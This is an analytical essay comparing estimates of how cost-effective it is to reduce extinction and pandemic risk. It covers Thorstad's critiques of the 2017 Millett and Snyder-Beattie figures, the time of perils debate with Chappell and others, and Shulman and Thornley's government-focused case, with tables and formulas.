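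Suppose 10 billion people are alive now and 10 billion would live in each of the next 100 generations, which makes a trillion later lives. For $1 million, a donor can cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or the chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity by two in a billion. Either choice saves 10 present lives in expectation. The second choice's effect on later lives depends on how survivors of the pandemic would behave.

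| Catastrophe | Later lives lost | Long-term value ratio | Later lives saved per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 |
| Half die, full recovery after two generations | 7.5 billion | 0.015 | 15 |
| Half die, every later generation is half as large | 500 billion | 1 | 1,000 |
| Half die, every later generation is 60% smaller | 600 billion | 1.2 | 1,200 |

Each outcome for the survivors matches a theory of fertility. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the gap closes. If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the gap never closes. In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic account of modern fertility, higher wages let parents afford more children but also increase the income they lose by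 taking time off to raise them. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden found that the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. They advise against reading much into these exact numbers. The Malthusian model fits modern fertility poorly because birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen, but Alexandrie and Eden accept that resources could limit the population again in the long run.

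The result depends less on the choice of fertility model when a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the factories, each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and the economic reasons for having children would not change. However, Alexandrie gives a pandemic as an example of a disaster that leaves capital intact, so for biosecurity the answer still depends on which fertility model is right.

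This objection weakens the case for singling out extinction, but it could make the $250 billion programme look more cost-effective. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 50 lost life-years for each death in a lesser disaster and nothing for missing descendants. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would remove about 1% of humanity. If the population stayed 1% smaller permanently, the loss would be 1% of 10¹⁶ life-years, or 10¹⁴, instead of 4 billion. At the top of Model 2's range, with 0.8 such pandemics a century and a 20% reduction in risk, the programme would cost under 2 cents per life-year, compared with $31 for preventing extinction. This is an extreme case. Partial recovery would raise the cost per life-year, as would deaths among people past childbearing age, which would leave few descendants missing.

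The same reasoning would also raise the estimated value of other ways of saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden consider spending $5,000 on bed nets to save one life and $40,000 on capital so that the extra person does not lower anyone's wages. In their model, this permanently enlarges the population by one part in 8 billion. With the 2017 paper's figure of 10¹⁶ future life-years, the $45,000 would buy 1.25 million life-years at about 4 cents each, less than a third of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of the cost per life-year of preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend this in practice, since it works only if the same fertility model holds indefinitely.

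## 2023 to 2026: whether a small chance of a safe future restores the estimate

Thorstad reaches his highest prices by assuming that every future century will be as dangerous as this one. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, extinction risk is high now because people have gained destructive technologies faster than the means to control them, but it will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If this is right, surviving the present century secures much of humanity's future, so reducing biological risk for one century is worth almost as much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

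Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave Thorstad an example in 2023. Suppose the total risk is 10% in each of three centuries and almost zero afterwards, which makes the chance of extinction 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A programme lowers this century's biological risk from 1% to 0.99%, and its total risk from 10% to 9.99%. The chance of extinction over the three centuries then falls to 27.0919%. That fall is about 81% of the reduction in this century's risk, because humanity has a 0.9 × 0.9 chance of surviving the two dangerous centuries that follow. With the 2017 figures for cost and future life-years, the programme costs 31 cents per life-year. The original formula gives 25 cents, and Thorstad's gives $250 if the 10% risk never falls.

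Grilo then assumed a future of 10²⁸ lives. With that many, the programme would beat GiveWell's best charities by a factor of more than 10,000 even if the hypothesis had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. But he was unsure how high biological risk is, and he agreed that a high risk today is in tension with a steep fall soon. Thorstad replied that his corrections have "some traction" if the hypothesis is true and much more if it is false. He thought the population correction might matter even more in a safe future, since people who expect one also tend to expect very large populations.

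How much of the 2017 estimate survives depends on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad modelled this in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his 2022 paper. If the risk is r in each of T dangerous centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that, surviving this century is worth

10¹² × {[1 − (1 − r)^T]/r + (1 − r)^(T−1) × (1 − s)/s} life-years

The table applies this formula to the 2017 prices, with r at 20% and s at one in 10,000.

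| Dangerous centuries | Increase over 2017 price | Model 1 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25-fold | $0.16–$6 | $22–$63 |
| 5 | 2.4-fold | $0.30–$12 | $44–$120 |
| 10 | 7.4-fold | $0.93–$37 | $130–$370 |
| 20 | 67-fold | $8–$340 | $1,200–$3,400 |
| 50 | 1,900-fold | $240–$9,700 | $34,000–$97,000 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on survival, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

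### Thorstad's doubts about a fall in risk

People who think extinction is likely usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, so anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this lacking in detail and tries to put a number on one part of it, greater unity between nations. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as they do. He concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most 20 times more important to those in charge, while the hypothesis needs the risk to fall by far more than that. But this calculation only covers a government's motive to reduce the risk. A world government could also end arms races and inspect every laboratory,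 which no single country can do.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption creates the risk in the model, whereas the danger from engineered pathogens comes from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. Scientists defend experiments on potential pandemic pathogens partly as preparation for pandemics, but accidents in those experiments are the source of the risk in Model 2. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, while in practice each country would prefer others to pay for global safety.

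Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six overall. Thorstad doubts that colonies within the solar system would stop an engineered pandemic, since people could carry the pathogen with them. His argument is less convincing for disease than for other threats, because a journey to Mars takes months and many infections would become apparent on the way. Distant star systems would be safer still, but Thorstad expects settling them to take many millennia. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of his argument, argues that an astronomical amount could still be at stake. The commenter titotal replied that people are unlikely to spread beyond the solar system until the extremely distant future.

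Thorstad leaves out artificial intelligence, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission because his later critics rely heavily on AI. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that a safely designed AI could watch for threats far more effectively than human police. Chappell calls both this and dispersal across the stars speculative, but thinks each deserves more than a negligible probability.

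### The argument from small probabilities

Neither Millett nor Snyder-Beattie appears to have published a reply to Thorstad, but others have defended the assumption of a long future. They mainly argue that even an improbable time of perils hypothesis can restore the estimate. Ord, for instance, appealed to a 1-in-400 chance that humanity will last as long as the nautilus, whose relatives were alive more than 400 million years ago. That chance alone would add at least a million years to humanity's expected future.

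In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) turned the point into a general rule. Thorstad had called the hypothesis "probably false" in 2022 and later described the arguments for it as "inconclusive". Chappell replied that neither judgment is enough, because a 1% chance of an enormous future can outweigh a 99% chance of a small one. The 2017 figures illustrate this. Under a constant 20% risk, survival this century is worth 5 × 10¹² life-years. Adding a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ raises the average to about 10¹⁴, with 95% of that coming from the unlikely case. To keep the average low, Thorstad would have to show that a long future is extremely unlikely, or that equally large bad outcomes cancel it out.

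In December 2025, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog applied similar reasoning to Thorstad's three corrections. The blogger thinks there is a real chance that very advanced AI would almost eliminate extinction risk for billions of years. As an illustration, he assumes a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one disaster, which together make preventing the disaster 100 times less valuable than if safety were certain to follow. A 1% chance that people will try to maximise their numbers divides the value by another 100. Neither reduction matters much beside a future of 10⁵² people, and he adds that digital minds could push the total far higher, perhaps to infinity. A commenter replied that this is no longer the simple case for reducing dangerous technology, because it also requires descendants who choose to multiply and a technology that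 can remove all other risks.

Thorstad responded on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism. He called the tactic "the nontrivial probability gambit" and complained that people who use it assign convenient probabilities to claims they have given little evidence for. Anyone can use the same tactic to support a rival scenario. Pascal argued that a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God, and critics answered that some other god might punish believers. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols" in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. Since rival scenarios cannot all be true, most must have tiny probabilities.

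He adds that the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims. The risk must be 10% to 20% now, fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million years or more without exception. He doubts that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even one in 100,000. If the estimate depends on three separate one-in-100 chances, their combined probability is one in a million. That would reduce 10¹⁶ life-years to 10¹⁰, far less than humanity can expect even at a constant 20% risk. The same reduction would still leave 10⁴⁶ people in a future of 10⁵².

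Thorstad is right that a probability needs support, but compulsory carols are a poor comparison for low risk. As one commenter noted, people want to survive and will work to lower the risk, whereas nobody is working towards compulsory carols. Humanity could also reach low risk in many ways, so that outcome can have a substantial probability even if each particular way is unlikely.

In replies on 26 and 29 December, Chappell said that Thorstad had misread a point about how expected value works as an attempt to establish a particular probability. He also denied that Thorstad's low starting probabilities should stand until someone refutes them. In his view, it takes great confidence to rule out interstellar settlement for two thousand years, or to dismiss the idea that AI might improve safety. Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand uncertainty, and that he gives no probability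 of his own because his arguments do not justify one. That caution is reasonable in a philosophy paper, but a funder comparing prices needs some probability, and leaving out the long future in effect sets it to zero.

In another exchange, under Chappell's October post, a commenter called tobycrisford first objected that belief in a long future requires absurd confidence about survival in later centuries. He withdrew the objection when he saw that the risk could decline gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. His revised view holds up on the 2017 terms, but the pace of the decline matters a great deal. If the risk is one in 5 this century, one in 10 in the next, then one in 15 and so on for a million years, the 2017 prices rise less than fivefold. If it instead goes from one in 5 to one in 6, then one in 7 and so on, they rise about 260-fold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie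 therefore don't need a drop as sudden and enormous as the one in Thorstad's version of the hypothesis.

### How large does the chance have to be?

Let p be the chance that surviving this century leads to the full 10¹⁶ life-years of the 2017 paper, and suppose that the risk otherwise stays at 20% per century. The price of a life-year is then

$2.5 × 10¹³ / (b × [p × 10¹⁶ + (1 − p) × 5 × 10¹²])

The table shows the p at which biosecurity matches the best global health charities, at $100 per life-year, and the cost per life-year when p is 1%. The last column replaces the million-year future with one of a billion years, or 10¹⁹ life-years. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, so a future of that length requires no space settlement or digital minds. The final two rows use the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

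| Estimate of biological risk | p needed for $100 | Price if p = 1% | Chance of a billion-year future needed for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.08%–5% | $12–$480 | 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 20,000 |
| Model 2, highest | 31% | $3,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Model 2, lowest | Impossible | $149,000 | 1 in 64 |
| Model 3 | 18%–50% | $1,700–$4,800 | 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Specialists, 1% | 0.2% | $24 | 1 in 500,000 |
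| Superforecasters, 0.01% | 25% | $2,400 | 1 in 4,000 |

If a safe future lasts a million years, Chappell's 1% chance of it is enough to meet the charity benchmark only if biological risk is above about one in 420 per century. The upper part of Model 1's range is that high, but none of the estimates in Models 2 or 3 are. A 1% chance of a billion-year future brings the cost below $100 for every risk estimate except the lowest in Model 2, where it is about $156. So meeting the benchmark with a small probability depends mainly on assuming a larger future than Millett and Snyder-Beattie did.

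Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own comparisons require a much smaller chance of a safe future. At p = 1%, every cost in the table is below the $250,000 cost of the cheapest ordinary biosecurity, and only Model 2's lowest estimate exceeds the $100,000 that rich countries pay for a year of healthy life. Even a modest chance of a safe future therefore restores their ranking within biosecurity, but not the hundredfold advantage they claimed.

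These thresholds assume that p is the same whether biological risk is high or low. If Blake is right that high risk now suggests a shorter future, p has to be higher on average to justify the same price.

A funder might also refuse to act on very small probabilities. Thorstad notes that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested ignoring those around one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel those around one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton sets the limit at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With Model 1's highest risk and p at 1%, the programme has a one-in-500,000 chance of securing the long future, which is below Condorcet's limit but above Borel's. With Model 3's highest risk, the chance is about one in 70 million, which is below both. For a future of 10⁵² people, a probability of 10⁻³⁴ would be enough to reach $100 even on Model 2's lowest estimate, but the price then depends entirely on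 whether anyone can sensibly assign such a small probability.

### Letting risk and value change over time

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán built a more flexible model for the research group Rethink Priorities. It works in years instead of centuries, and lets the user choose how risk changes, how the value of each year grows and how long a safety measure lasts. The results below are for a 0.01% relative cut in extinction risk that lasts five years. Their unit is the value of one year of the present world.

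| How risk changes | Value per year stays constant | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| One time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 |
| Gradual exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

If value is constant over time, a time of perils makes the cut in risk only about 18 times more valuable. The figures imply a later risk of about 0.01% a year, as in a worked example in the report. Humanity would then last only about 10,000 years on average, and an average of a million years would require a later risk 100 times lower. Cubic growth in value, which modellers have used to represent expansion through space, has a far greater effect. Muñoz Morán says that it multiplies the value of the cut under a time of perils by 11 million, although the table gives a factor of about six million. A second dangerous period lowers the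 value by less than a fifth.

Muñoz Morán doubts that most safety measures would keep working for more than 50 years, partly because political and technological change would weaken them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 100 years in their 2017 estimate.

### A case that does not need the long future

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid the dispute by counting mainly people alive now. They consider a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646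 billion. About 80% of this goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone is more than the programme's cost.

The assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of this calculation. Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk estimates from Ord. Those estimates imply a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe per decade, so the programme would have to remove about 5% of the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending would remove 1% of extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure with little more than the judgement that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours.

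It also values lives as a government would. If we count everyone in the world and assume 50 years are lost per death, the programme would save 250 million life-years at about $1,600 each. That is good value for a rich country, but 16 times what the best global health charities spend to save a life-year. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against calculating benefits from the distant future and then judging them by the thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because voters would not accept the resulting level of spending. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made this kind of comparison when they compared their undiscounted cost figures with rich countries' health budgets.

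Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument about pandemics alone, which doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would justify spending $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures they list would cost.
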